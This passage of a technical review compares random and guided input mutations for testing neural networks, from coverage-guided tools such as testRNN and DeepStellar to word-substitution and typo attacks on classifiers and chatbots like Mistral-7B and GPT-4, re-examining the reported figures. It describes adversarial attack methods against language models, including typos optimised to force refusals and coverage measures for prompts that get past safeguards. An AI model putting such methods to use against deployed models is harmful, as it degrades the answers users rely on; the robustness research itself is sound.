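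That difference can still be large for a single sentence. In one of the paper's examples, "no it was n't black Monday", the original perplexity was 259.67. Replacing "Monday" with "due" raised the perplexity to 357.38, and replacing the word with a dollar sign, as RNN-Test did, raised it to 513.91.

A replaced character likewise gives the spell checker a new typo to correct. If the error figures count characters, a spell checker that copied the typo into its output would add one error per sentence. Random replacement added 1.47, so uncorrected typos could account for much of the increase. There are also far fewer characters than words to choose from. In the 2019 examples, most of the gradient methods picked the same character, and Guo and colleagues suggested that the small choice of embeddings left the search little room to improve.

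A speech recording gives a search many more values to change. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 samples a second, according to Carlini and Wagner, so a four-second recording contains 64,000 numbers. A gradient search can make many tiny changes that all push the output the same way, whereas the effects of random noise largely cancel, as they did for the linear classifier. A method that may replace only one word cannot combine changes like this. Guo and colleagues did not test replacing ten words, but the gradient search could then combine ten harmful choices, and random replacement would probably do a smaller fraction of the gradient search's damage than it does with one word.

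### Two rates that are easy to misread

On the language model, random replacement had a generation rate of 100%, compared with 95.78% for the FGSM-based method and 93.59% for the DLFuzz-based one. A word can always be replaced, so the 100% is automatic and is not evidence that random replacement found failures more reliably. The gradient methods score lower because they sometimes reach the limit on the multiplier before any other word becomes the nearest. Both still produced a higher average perplexity than random replacement did.

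A method with a higher generation rate can do less damage. Suppose one method replaces a word with a close synonym in each of 100 sentences, a rate of 100%, and leaves the perplexity at 150. Another finds a replacement in only 90 of the sentences, a rate of 90%, but doubles the perplexity of each of those 90. A rate of zero does show that a method did no damage, because it changed nothing. In the 2021 experiment, a search guided by neuron coverage alone never found a replacement on the language model, and the perplexity stayed at 150.46.

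Methods can differ even when their generation rates are equal. In 2019 Guo and colleagues brought every method up to 100% on the spell checker. When a search failed, they tried other characters in the sentence, and if none worked, they used random replacement. As a result, about 2.6% of the inputs credited to the loss-based search were random replacements.

The success rate on speech can mislead in a different way. It counts the recordings on which the recogniser did worse after the change, so noise can have a success rate of 40.67% even though the average error fell. Suppose noise adds one error to each of eight recordings, removes a total of 11 errors from five others and leaves the other seven unchanged. The success rate is then 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, but the total number of errors falls from 110 to 107, which gives the reported average of 5.35. The search that used only cell-state coverage showed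 the same pattern, with an average error of 5.35 and a success rate of 55%.

Some of the successes also don't meet the strict definition of an adversarial input, because the recogniser had already failed on the original. In the paper's example, it transcribed the unchanged recording as "the shop as closed on mondays" and the changed one as "the shop as close tan monas".

### How fair the comparison was

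The main weakness is that Guo and colleagues do not give the size of the Gaussian noise, although they report that RNN-Test's changes to speech had an average L2 norm below 0.04. Very quiet noise would have done no damage even if its direction made no difference, so the experiment does not show how the two methods compare at equal loudness. They also give no unit for the 0.04. It cannot refer to the 16-bit numbers in which DeepSpeech's recordings are stored, because then no sample would have moved by even a twentieth of the smallest possible step.

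Experiments that report the loudness of both kinds of noise also found that optimised noise is more damaging than random noise. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested DeepSpeech with both kinds at the same maximum amplitude, and the random noise caused far fewer serious errors. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper. On its largest version, white noise as loud as the speech gave a word error rate of 32.6%, while optimised noise with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude gave 34.1%. These results make the contrast that Guo and colleagues found on speech believable, although their figures cannot show how large it is.

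The size of a change also matters for text, even when every method changes just one word. In the 2019 version, the combination that gave the language model its highest perplexity, 299.60, moved embeddings by an average L2 distance of 6,210 before looking for the nearest word. The loss-based search moved them by only 28. When Guo and colleagues scaled all the moves down to less than 21, that combination was the only one that still beat random replacement, by just 1.7%. The test was demanding for the searches, because random replacement could still jump to any word in the vocabulary, but it suggests that some of their advantage came from longer moves.

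Twenty recordings are enough to distinguish a success rate of 100% from one of about 40%, since a method with a true success rate of 86% would succeed on all 20 only about 5% of the time. The spell checker result is less certain, partly because the number of sentences tested is unclear. The reported success rates of 73.61% and 76.39% match 53 and 55 sentences out of 72, but no whole number out of 160 gives either figure. With 72 sentences, the 12-point gap between random replacement and the best version of RNN-Test has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Repeating the experiment three times reduces the effect of luck in the random changes but adds no new sentences. The 40.67% for speech is also odd, since 24 successes in 60 trials would give 40% and 25 would give 41.67%.

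Guo and colleagues tuned RNN-Test's settings separately for each model and did not list them in the paper. If they used the same seeds for tuning and testing, the results would favour the search. They also tested two versions of RNN-Test, and neither was best on all three models. The shares of 59% and 79% compare random changes with whichever version did better, which makes random changes look slightly worse than they would if either version had been chosen in advance.

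The random method also had only one attempt per seed in each run. RNN-Test took an average of 3 seconds per input on the language model, 11 on the spell checker and 24 on the recogniser, long enough to try several random replacements. On the spell checker, a second random try would raise the success rate from 64.58% to as much as 87% if the tries were independent. The gain would be smaller if the same sentences tended to fail each time, and zero if each sentence always failed or always succeeded. The best search reached 76.39%, near the middle of that range, so two random tries per sentence might have matched it.

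## Mutation steered by internal coverage: testRNN and DeepStellar

RNN-Test computes its changes from gradients. Two other tools for recurrent networks, testRNN and DeepStellar, mutate inputs at random and use the network's internal states to decide which mutants to keep. Both try to raise coverage, the share of predefined internal states that the test inputs have triggered. Coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where testers record which lines of a program their tests have run, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs.

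Huang, Sun and colleagues drew up three such lists for LSTMs in *Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). The results below come from their 2021 revision. Boundary coverage concerns the forget gate, which sets how much of its memory the network keeps at each step. A step is covered once the gate's average value there exceeds 0.8 for at least one input. Step-wise coverage requires the hidden state to change sharply from one step to the next. Temporal coverage summarises the hidden state over a stretch of the input as five values, each in one of three ranges, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible patterns.

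The handwritten-digit network reads an image one row at a time, and Huang and colleagues examined rows 4 to 24. Boundary coverage therefore has 21 conditions, and a test set that triggers 12 of them has a coverage of 57%.

### The two mutation functions

testRNN's random mutations depend on the kind of input. For images and video, it adds Gaussian noise of fixed strength. For film reviews, it replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words. For a network that predicts a chemical property from a string of symbols describing a molecule, it lists the atoms in a different order, which leaves the molecule unchanged.

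Targeted mutation is a genetic search built on the same random changes:

1. The tool takes a condition that no test has triggered and finds the existing test case that comes closest to triggering it.
2. It makes several random mutants of that case.
3. It measures how far each mutant is from the condition and keeps the closest few, including earlier cases if they are still among the best.
4. It mutates those again, and stops when one triggers the condition or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

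For boundary coverage, the distance is the threshold minus the gate's value, so a mutant that brings the gate to 0.7 is 0.1 away. For temporal coverage, the tool adds up how far each of the five values lies outside its required range. Huang and colleagues leave out crossover, the step in which a genetic algorithm combines two parents, because splicing two texts may produce nonsense.

This search is designed to increase coverage, and any failures it finds are a by-product. If one mutant brings the gate to 0.79 and is classified correctly, while another brings it to 0.60 and is misclassified, the search ranks the first higher. Failures affect only the selection of the next test case to work on, which gives some priority to inputs that have already caused errors.

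In the original June 2019 version of the tool, Huang and colleagues deliberately generated test cases without using coverage, to avoid "gaming against criteria", and measured coverage only to assess the finished test set. The genetic search in the 2021 version uses coverage to guide generation, so a high coverage figure is no longer independent evidence that the tests are good.

### What the genetic search gained

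Huang and colleagues started from 200 seeds for each network and averaged the results of five runs. They generated 10,000 test cases with each method, except for the molecules, where they generated 2,000.

| Network | Failures, random | Failures, targeted | Distinct seeds broken, random | Distinct seeds broken, targeted | Average size, random | Average size, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
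| Handwritten digits | 226 | 244 | 18 | 32 | 1.180 | 1.497 |
| Film reviews | 308 | 367 | 88 | 97 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Molecules | 812 | 834 | 190 | 194 | – | – |
| Video | 3,613 | 4,201 | 112 | 156 | 1.031 | 1.251 |

Targeted mutation found more failures on all four networks, but only 3% to 19% more. The difference of 18 failures for digits could be due to chance. If failures were independent, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 22, and the average difference over five runs by about 10. Failures from the same seed are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

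The number of distinct seeds broken rose more convincingly on the digits, from 18 with random mutation to 32 with targeted mutation. Random mutation broke each of its seeds about 13 times and targeted mutation about eight, so the total numbers of failures are nearly the same. A tester who wants to know which inputs are fragile learns more from targeted mutation.

Coverage rose much faster than failures did. On the digits, boundary coverage went from 57% to 100% and step-wise coverage from 52% to 100%, while failures increased by 8%.

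### How much of the gain comes from larger changes

The targeted failures on digits were 27% larger in L2 norm than the random ones, probably because the genetic search mutates its own mutants, so the noise builds up. Two independent rounds of equal noise have a combined L2 norm 41% larger than that of one round.

The linear classifier gives a rough estimate of how much that extra size raises the failure rate. If each seed received about 50 test cases, random mutation caused failures in 25% of the cases from the 18 seeds where it found any. In the linear model, noise that is 27% longer would raise that rate to 30%, or about 270 failures from those seeds alone. The targeted search found 244, so the larger changes could account for the whole gain.

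The film reviews don't fit this explanation. Size there is roughly the share of words changed, and the targeted failures had fewer words changed, about 10% compared with 14%. The 19% gain on reviews is therefore the best evidence in the table that steering by coverage helps.

These sizes are hard to interpret because they all exceed the tool's limits for a valid change, which were 0.01 for digits, 0.05 for reviews and 0.1 for video. Either the limits are on a different scale or Huang and colleagues didn't apply them, and they don't explain which.

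An earlier set of figures for testRNN shows a larger gain and a much larger difference in the size of the changes. Guo and colleagues quote 26 failures in 2,000 random cases on handwritten digits, with an average change of 1.051, and 63 failures in 2,000 targeted cases, with an average change of 4.028. The targeted search found 2.4 times as many failures with changes 3.8 times as large. In the linear model, noise that causes a failure 1.3% of the time would do so 28% of the time if it were 3.8 times larger, whereas the targeted search had a failure rate of only 3.15%. This calculation is only a guide, because a real network isn't linear and the averages may cover only the changes that succeeded. Still, a fair test would have included random noise at a size of about 4.

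Guo and colleagues compare these figures with their own result on the same kind of task, where RNN-Test succeeded in 69.6% of cases. That figure is a share of seeds, because RNN-Test made one changed image from each of 500 originals and 348 of them caused a failure, whereas the 3.15% for testRNN is a share of all generated images. If those 2,000 images also came from 500 originals, as Guo and colleagues indicate, the 63 failures came from at most 63 seeds, or 12.6%. RNN-Test's success rate would then be at least 5.5 times as high as testRNN's, rather than 22 times. Guo and colleagues also trained their own network, which was 96.88% accurate on unchanged images, compared with 98.7% for the one in the 2021 testRNN experiments.

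### DeepStellar's map of hidden states

*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues) measures coverage on a grid of simplified hidden states. It runs the training data through the network and records the hidden state at every step. It then reduces each state to its position along the few directions in which the states vary most, and divides each direction into equal intervals. Three directions with ten intervals each give a grid of 1,000 cells. For an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits, the training data visited 632 of these cells and made 6,186 different moves between them. State coverage is the share of the 632 cells that a test set visits, and transition coverage is the share of the 6,186 moves that it makes.

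The search picks an input from a queue and applies a random transformation that should leave the digit recognisable. If the network misclassifies the mutant, the tool records a failure. If the network classifies it correctly and the mutant reaches a new cell or makes a new move, the mutant joins the queue and may be mutated again. testRNN's genetic search measures how close a mutant came to an uncovered state, while this search checks only whether the mutant reached one.

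Du and colleagues ran each method for six hours from the same 100 seeds and averaged the results of five runs. They tested the LSTM and a second digit classifier based on a GRU, a simpler kind of recurrent network.

| Measure | State-guided | Transition-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: distinct failures | 87,596 | 41,614 | 2,219 |
| LSTM: state coverage | 97.8% | 97.8% | 86.2% |
| LSTM: transition coverage | 53.4% | 96.4% | 73.9% |
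| GRU: distinct failures | 69,777 | 35,228 | 19,738 |
| GRU: state coverage | 95.9% | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| GRU: transition coverage | 42.8% | 93.9% | 71.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, guided testing generated three times more adversarial inputs than random testing. That matches the GRU results, where the best ratio is 3.5, but the printed numbers for the LSTM give a ratio of 39. A digit missing from 2,219 would explain the discrepancy, though this is a guess.

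Even in these results, higher coverage did not reliably go with more failures. Transition guidance had the highest coverage overall but found about half as many failures as state guidance. Random testing had higher transition coverage than state guidance on both networks but found far fewer failures.

The table also doesn't show how often a mutant failed, because Du and colleagues fixed the running time and did not report how many mutants each method tested. Mutants of mutants can drift further from the seed, so larger changes may again explain part of the advantage.

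### How the mutation operator changes the baseline

Huang and colleagues later ran both tools on a digit classifier, from 100 seeds and with 100,000 test cases each. DeepStellar's search found 1,588 failures with state guidance and 1,661 with transition guidance. testRNN found 1,778 with random mutation and 1,830 with its genetic search. Random mutation thus found more failures than DeepStellar's search, which had outperformed random testing by a factor of at least three in its inventors' own experiment.

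These results can both be correct, because "random" refers to a different procedure in each. Random mutation in testRNN means adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. DeepStellar applies transformations to whole images, which elsewhere in the paper include rotation, shearing and changes of contrast. Comparing 1,778 with 1,588 therefore cannot separate the effect of the search from that of the mutation operator, since both differed. The budgets also differed, because the first experiment fixed the time and the second fixed the number of test cases. State guidance lost its two-to-one lead over transition guidance in the second experiment, perhaps because that lead had come from testing more mutants in six hours.

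The comparison within testRNN is cleaner because the genetic search uses the same operator as the random baseline. The genetic search's advantage was 3%, although it raised boundary coverage from 57% to 100% and temporal coverage from 70% to 100%.

The operator and the network together also had a much larger effect than the search in the four-network experiment. Random mutation caused a failure in 2.3% of cases on digits and 41% on molecules, an 18-fold difference, while the genetic search never improved on it by more than 19%. A tester who chooses an operator that preserves meaning but is unfamiliar to the network is already using knowledge in the random baseline. For example, a chemist knows that reordering the atoms of a molecule cannot change the property, but the network may never have learned this.

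At first testRNN changed images by gradient steps, and later it used Gaussian noise. A failure rate for its mutations therefore means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

### Are the failures different from one another?

Huang and colleagues, who developed testRNN, argue that coverage is useful because it makes test sets more varied. To support this, they collected equal numbers of failures from testRNN and from gradient attacks around two digit seeds, and also examined failures from DeepStellar. They scored each set by the average cosine between pairs of changes to the input, with the sign reversed. A score of −1 means that all the changes point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that their directions are mostly unrelated.

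The gradient attacks scored −0.598 and −0.556 on the two seeds, DeepStellar −0.468 and −0.438, and testRNN −0.277 and −0.289. Failures from gradient attacks cluster because the gradient leads repeated searches from one seed towards the same part of the boundary. These attacks find a weakness quickly but tend to find the same one again. The failures from testRNN were also about half as large as those from the gradient attacks.

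Much of testRNN's variety probably comes from the noise itself. Most pixels in these images are black, and because the tool keeps values within the permitted range, noise can only lighten them. Two independent draws of noise therefore partly agree. For pixels that start fully black or fully white, the average cosine similarity between two draws is 1/π, which corresponds to a score of −0.32. The failures from testRNN were about this varied, so random mutation without coverage guidance, which Huang and colleagues left out of the comparison, might have scored just as well.

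Huang and colleagues also argue that the failures testRNN finds are more natural. A gradient attack on a film review replaced important words and made the text hard to follow, while testRNN's edits left it readable. This advantage also comes from the mutation operator, so random mutation shares it. They state that all four operations preserve the meaning of a review, but a random deletion can change the meaning by removing the word "not".

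### Doubts about coverage

Guo and colleagues cite two 2019 studies that questioned the usefulness of coverage for image networks. Li and colleagues suggested that guiding a search by neuron coverage adds little because it produces changes similar to those of ordinary adversarial searches. Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Guo and colleagues found weak positive or even negative correlations on their own three models. Some coverage measures are also too easy to satisfy, since at most four inputs brought neuron coverage to 100% on Guo and colleagues' language model.

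Huang and colleagues answer that coverage and gradient attacks complement each other. They cite a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues in which retraining on failures from coverage-guided tests made networks more robust, but not necessarily against gradient attacks. Retraining on gradient attacks likewise did not necessarily protect against coverage-guided ones. If this holds generally, coverage may still help find other faults, even if it correlates only weakly with robustness to gradient attacks.

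Novel inputs can raise coverage whether or not they cause errors, which weakens the second argument for coverage guidance, that adversarial inputs raise it. Du and colleagues measured this on Mozilla's DeepSpeech, starting with 100 recordings that visited 67.9% of the cells on their map. Adding 1,100 ordinary variants, with changes such as different speed, volume or background noise, raised coverage to 74.5%. Adding 1,100 adversarial recordings instead raised it to 74.1%. On a finer map, the ordinary variants raised coverage from 13.7% to 26.0% and the adversarial ones to 35.4%. The adversarial recordings were goal-specific attacks and had higher word error rates, which Du and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. They did not run the guided search on speech.

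Ren and colleagues made the same comparison for transformers in 2026, with better controls. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 altered versions that the model still classified correctly. Across 33 combinations of coverage measure and model type, the correctly classified versions produced 97% as much extra coverage as the adversarial ones. The average difference was about 0.3 percentage points. Many of the small differences were statistically significant, so coverage responds to errors, but far too weakly for testers to detect failures with it.

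Coverage did better as a measure of diversity. It was higher for more dispersed test sets in 26 of the 33 combinations, and for sets with a more even mix of categories in 30. This supports the claim that coverage measures diversity, although a tester could count the categories directly with much less work.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the choice of edits. Without guidance, 1,589 of 10,000 generated texts were adversarial, and with it 2,045 were. They call the increase slight and report it as 4.56%, which is the difference in percentage points (their introduction gives 3.35%). The relative increase over the random baseline is 29%, more than testRNN gained on any of its four networks. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on the computing resources needed to record a large model's internal states for every test.

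Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that neuron coverage measures the wrong thing for chatbots. Any change of subject activates different neurons, so a set of harmless questions about many topics can score well without testing the model's refusals. They instead record the model's hidden states on a small set of harmful requests and find the main directions in which those states vary. They then measure how thoroughly a test set covers these directions, alone and in combination. Repeated or harmless prompts should add little to the score, and prompts that get past the model's safeguards should add more. Wei and colleagues report that their measure meets these requirements better than neuron coverage does.

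This brings coverage closer to the failures that testers care about, but the result then depends on the initial requests. If those requests omit a kind of harm, the measure may not show that a test set omits it too. Wei and colleagues use the measure to rank test sets and select attack prompts, so their results are more about choosing among prompts than about mutating a single seed.

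## Text classifiers: random and guided edits under the same limits

Most searches against text classifiers use the classifier's output scores instead of its internal states. The usual method replaces words, using a source of replacements, constraints that reject any that spoil the meaning or grammar, and a search that decides which words to replace. The source and the constraints determine which texts the search may produce, so a comparison isolates the effect of the search only if both are kept the same. Yoo and colleagues mention a 2019 comparison in which the new method, unlike the method it was compared with, had no constraint on meaning. In their own benchmark, they fixed the permitted texts and varied only the search.

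### Three searches on one sentence

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a charming film with a clever script" a 90% chance of being positive. A search may replace "charming" with "pleasant" or "quaint", "film" with "movie" or "picture", "clever" with "smart" or "crafty", and "script" with "screenplay" or "plot". There are 3^4 − 1 = 80 changed versions, and the classifier fails on any that it scores below 50%.

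Greedy search with word-importance ranking first deletes each of the four words in turn and measures how far the score drops. Suppose the order of importance is "charming", "clever", "script", "film". The search tries both replacements for "charming" and keeps "quaint", which lowers the score to 66%. It then does the same for "clever", where "crafty" lowers the score to 52%, and for "script", where "plot" lowers it to 40%. It has made 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 queries and changed three words.

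Plain greedy search skips the ranking and tries every remaining swap in each round. Here it reaches the same text after 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 queries.

Beam search carries several texts forward from each round. With a beam width of two, it keeps both "quaint", at 66%, and "crafty", at 72%, and tries six more swaps on each. "Crafty" and "plot" together give 45%, so the search succeeds after 8 + 12 = 20 queries with only two words changed. Greedy search missed this pair because it had kept only "quaint".

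### What the search contributes

Yoo and colleagues attacked an LSTM and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Both models classified film and Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and BERT also judged whether one sentence followed from another. The attacks replaced words with neighbours in a table of word vectors, or with words from the synonym dictionary WordNet or from HowNet, a dictionary that links words through shared units of meaning. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and automatic similarity scores had to stay at 0.9 or higher.

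The table gives the success rates against BERT on 500 film reviews, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

| Search | Word-vector neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, best replacement | 17.6% (12) | 53.4% (24) | 48.8% (49) |
| Importance ranking | 17.8% (28) | 55.6% (40) | 53.6% (58) |
| Greedy | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
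| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of changed texts towards the best ones found so far. Across the experiments, it needed about six times as many queries as beam search, and its success rate was 1.2% higher on average.

The source of replacement words mattered more than the search method. Switching from word-vector neighbours to HowNet nearly quadrupled beam search's success rate. The best and worst searches in the table differ by only 4.2 points with word-vector neighbours but by 33.6 points with HowNet, so a better search helps more when it has more words to choose from.

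The order in which words were replaced made little difference on film reviews, but it could matter on the longer Yelp reviews. With HowNet replacements, importance ranking succeeded on 92.3% of the Yelp reviews and random order on 72.3%. This is probably because the similarity limit applies to the whole text, so replacing unimportant words uses up the allowed change. Random order also made larger edits, changing 7.5% of the words in the Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, compared with 2.4% for beam search.

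Ranking words by the size of their gradient was less reliable than ranking them by how much the score changed when each was deleted. Gradient ranking reached 77.6% on Yelp with HowNet, only slightly above random order, and 68.4% on the sentence pairs, well below random order's 82.6%.

Since even the random-order search is guided, none of these figures shows what unguided edits would achieve.

### Random replacements under strict and loose constraints

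Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tested methods closer to a random baseline in *Don't Search for a Search Method*. The simplest visits the words in random order and draws one permitted replacement for each. A second version cycles through the words until the label changes or its queries run out, and can replace the same word more than once. They also tested two other rules, one that always picks the farthest permitted neighbour and one that always picks the closest.

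These heuristics pick a replacement without querying the model, but they query it after each swap and undo the swap if it made the score worse. The abstract's description of them as working without queries is therefore true only of how they pick replacements. They are guided random searches, or close relatives, so purely random edits would probably do somewhat worse.

Berger and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews by replacing words with their word-vector neighbours. The strict setting uses Yoo and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, the lax setting lowers it to 0.7, and the last setting only requires replacements to come from a list of the 50 nearest neighbours. Average query counts are again in brackets.

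| Method | Strict | Lax | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random replacement per word | 11.5% (5) | 33.6% (9) | 68.3% (12) |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% (5) | 36.1% (8) | 78.3% (11) |
| Repeated random replacement | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| Random order, best replacement | 16.8% (13) | 76.7% (55) | 99.6% (173) |
| Importance ranking | 17.8% (30) | 78.2% (67) | 99.6% (154) |
| Estimated gradient | 20.4% (33) | 60.5% (66) | 97.9% (119) |
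| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100% (2,504) |

Berger and colleagues had set out to test the estimated-gradient method, which samples neighbours of a word, measures how each one changes the score, and combines the results to estimate the direction of a better word. Under strict constraints, it did slightly better than importance ranking and slightly worse than beam search. Without constraints, taking the farthest neighbour succeeded on 78.3% of the reviews with about a tenth as many queries as the gradient method. They concluded that the benchmark tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

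They are right about the strict constraints. At a similarity of 0.9, the average word in their table of vectors has 0.72 permitted neighbours. Words with at least one neighbour average 2.63, so only about 27% of words can be replaced (0.72 ÷ 2.63). With two or three candidates, a random draw has a good chance of picking the best one. Several very different searches also level off near 22%, which suggests that most of the reviews have no adversarial version within these limits.

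The results in the lax setting, which appear only in the paper's appendix, weaken the broader conclusion. Beam search succeeded on 90.2% of the reviews there, while a single random replacement per word succeeded on 33.6%. Most of the gap came from picking the best replacement instead of a random one, which raised the rate to 76.7% even with the words still taken in random order. Ranking the words by importance added only 1.5 points. A benchmark with these looser limits can distinguish good searches from bad ones, although the extra success requires many more queries.

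With no constraints the gap narrows again, because almost any set of swaps fools the classifier. But the successful texts from one random replacement per word had 50.6% of their words changed, which few readers would call a slight change, compared with 8.9% for beam search. Search therefore helped most under moderate limits, because a random draw covers most of the options when limits are very tight, and nearly every edit does damage when they are very loose.

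### How large random edits must be to catch up

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues varied the size of random edits. They attacked six models that classify memes as hateful or harmless from the image and its caption. The permitted edits included typos, split words, emojis and lookalike characters. A guided beam search generated small random edits and kept those that most lowered the model's confidence in the right answer.

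For comparison, the researchers made random edits of three sizes. Light edits had the same maximum edit distance as the guided ones, medium edits had the same average, and heavy edits had no limit. When the guided search could query the attacked model, it changed the label of 25% to 30% of the memes that the model had classified correctly. Heavy random edits had about the same effect, but they left text that, according to the paper, "carries no human-interpretable message". Light random edits changed 9% to 15% of the labels, while guided edits changed 16% to 19% even when the search had queried only a similar model.

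The appendix also lists edit-distance limits of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.5 for light, medium and heavy edits, which conflicts with the description of heavy edits as unlimited. If the guided search kept to the light limit, it could alter up to three characters of a 50-character caption, while a heavy edit would alter 25 or more. In that case, random edits had to be at least seven times as large to match the guided search.

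This comparison probably understates how well the guided search did. The models were only 59% to 63% accurate on a two-answer task, so many of their correct answers were close to guesses and would change after almost any edit. Heavy edits also remove information the task requires, because whether a meme is hateful depends on how its caption and image combine. If a model's answer changes because the caption is gone, the edited meme isn't a useful adversarial example.

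The gap was much wider for images. Gaussian noise of the same magnitude as the adversarial changes altered 5% to 8% of the correct labels, while a gradient search with full access to the model altered 98% on models where gradients could reach the image.

### When a larger edit stops being a valid test

A changed text is a valid test only if people who read it would still give the original answer. Edit distance predicts this poorly. Dropping one diacritic turns the Polish word "kąt" (angle) into "kat" (executioner), while a dozen typos may leave a paragraph clear.

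Automatic similarity scores also let doubtful edits through. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) describe a search that changed a film review's praise from "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed". Llama-3-8B, a chatbot model from Meta, then switched its rating of the review from positive to negative. The edit counted as a success because the new text passed their similarity threshold of 0.84. But most of the praise was in the word "refreshingly", and a reader might well agree that the edited review is negative.

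In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators who knew that a text had been attacked and read it carefully located altered spellings with 96% accuracy. They were worse at finding synonyms. Readers can usually work out what a misspelt word should be, but a bad synonym can change the meaning of the text without being noticed.

This problem affects targeted edits more than random ones of the same size, because a search for important words tends to damage the words that carry the meaning, while random edits often change words that hardly matter. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, warn that damage to important words can make a text unintelligible to people too. They limited character edits to about 15% of a word's length, with a maximum of four characters.

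The only reliable way to check whether the edits changed the correct answer is to have people label the edited texts. Suppose guided edits change the model's answer on 40 texts out of 100 and random edits on 20. If readers also change their answers on 15 of the 40 and 2 of the 20, guided edits produced 25 valid failures and random edits 18. Guided edits then found about 1.4 times as many valid failures as random edits, rather than the twofold difference in the raw counts.

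### Random and optimised typos

The benchmarks above used models that are now outdated, and later work moved to chatbots and to typing errors, which are common. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, allowed four kinds of error: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting one, and adding a space. Their search uses the gradient to find influential words and makes a batch of random typos in them. It keeps the typo that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", then starts the next round from the edited question. The random baseline uses the same four kinds of error but chooses the word, letter and typo at random, without feedback.

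They tested models on school mathematics, a mixture of hard reasoning tasks and exam questions. With four typos per question, the average accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, fell from 50.1% to 47.5% for random typos and to 38.2% for optimised ones. The drop from random typos was thus 22% as large as the drop from optimised ones. For Gemma-7B, Google's model of similar size, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 45.0% for random typos and to 37.0% for optimised ones, so the random drop was only 4% as large.

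On the mathematics problems, one optimised typo lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy about as much as four random ones. The model solved 43.7% of the original problems, 38.6% with one optimised typo and 39.2% with four random typos. With eight optimised typos, it solved only 19.2%.

These typos harmed GPT-4's performance less. Eight typos per question lowered its score on a sample of 100 mathematics problems from 88% to 81%. That drop is too large to support Gan and colleagues' interpretation that typos have negligible influence on a model with human-level comprehension. They had also optimised the typos on Mistral-7B, so the test could not show how much the most harmful typos for GPT-4 would lower its score.

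Choosing which words to misspell accounts for part of this advantage. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing words on small Polish-language classifiers. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to an answer by testing the model on different combinations of words. Choosing words by plain gradients worked about as well as choosing them at random, much as it had on some of Yoo and colleagues' tasks.

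On a Polish version of BERT, one of the classifiers, keyboard errors in the three words that SHAP ranked highest changed 11.0% of the correct answers. With gradient ranking, it took ten misspelt words to change 10.6%. If random choice matches gradient ranking, it needs about three times as many misspelt words as SHAP for a similar effect. The researchers then used a small classifier's SHAP rankings to choose which words to misspell in texts for larger models. In their appendix, they report that ranking words by importance made attacks on language models significantly more effective than picking words at random. Keyboard errors changed 35% of Mistral-7B's correct answers on cyberbullying, but only 3% on reviews of hotels and doctors.

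The choice of which words to change also matters in attacks on detectors of machine-written text. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), the success rate of one attack fell by 20.81 points when it changed random tokens instead of important ones.

### Word changes on current language models

Chatbots often don't reveal their output probabilities, so Formento and colleagues prompted the model to state its confidence and used that as a score. Their search selects up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps any that lower the stated confidence. On three classification tasks, it succeeded on 20% to 46% of the texts for Llama-3-8B and 18% to 39% for Mistral-7B. A method without optimisation, in which the model generates new wordings, succeeded on 0.3% to 3.6%.

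On film reviews, the optimised search succeeded on 19.7% of texts and the model's own rewording on 2.2%, with almost the same number of queries to Llama-3-8B (about 22 and 21 per text). The difference doesn't measure the value of feedback alone, because the model's rewording was not a random draw from the synonyms used in the search. The two methods therefore also differed in the edits they allowed.

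Even in recent papers, an attack described as random may be guided. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) describes an attack that uses random common typos, but it tries them repeatedly to lower the model's stated confidence, so it is a guided random search by the definitions used here.

Chan and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison from 2026. Whenever their gradient-guided search replaced a token, they made a second text with a random token in the same position. The two texts differ only in the inserted tokens, so the comparison isolates the choice of replacement. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 300 Wikipedia passages. The output change below is the normalised edit distance between the model's continuations of the original and altered texts.

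| Model and share of tokens changed | Loss, random | Loss, optimised | Output change, random | Output change, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, up to 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2, up to 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, up to 5% | 3.92 | 4.48 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, up to 30% | 8.61 | 9.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

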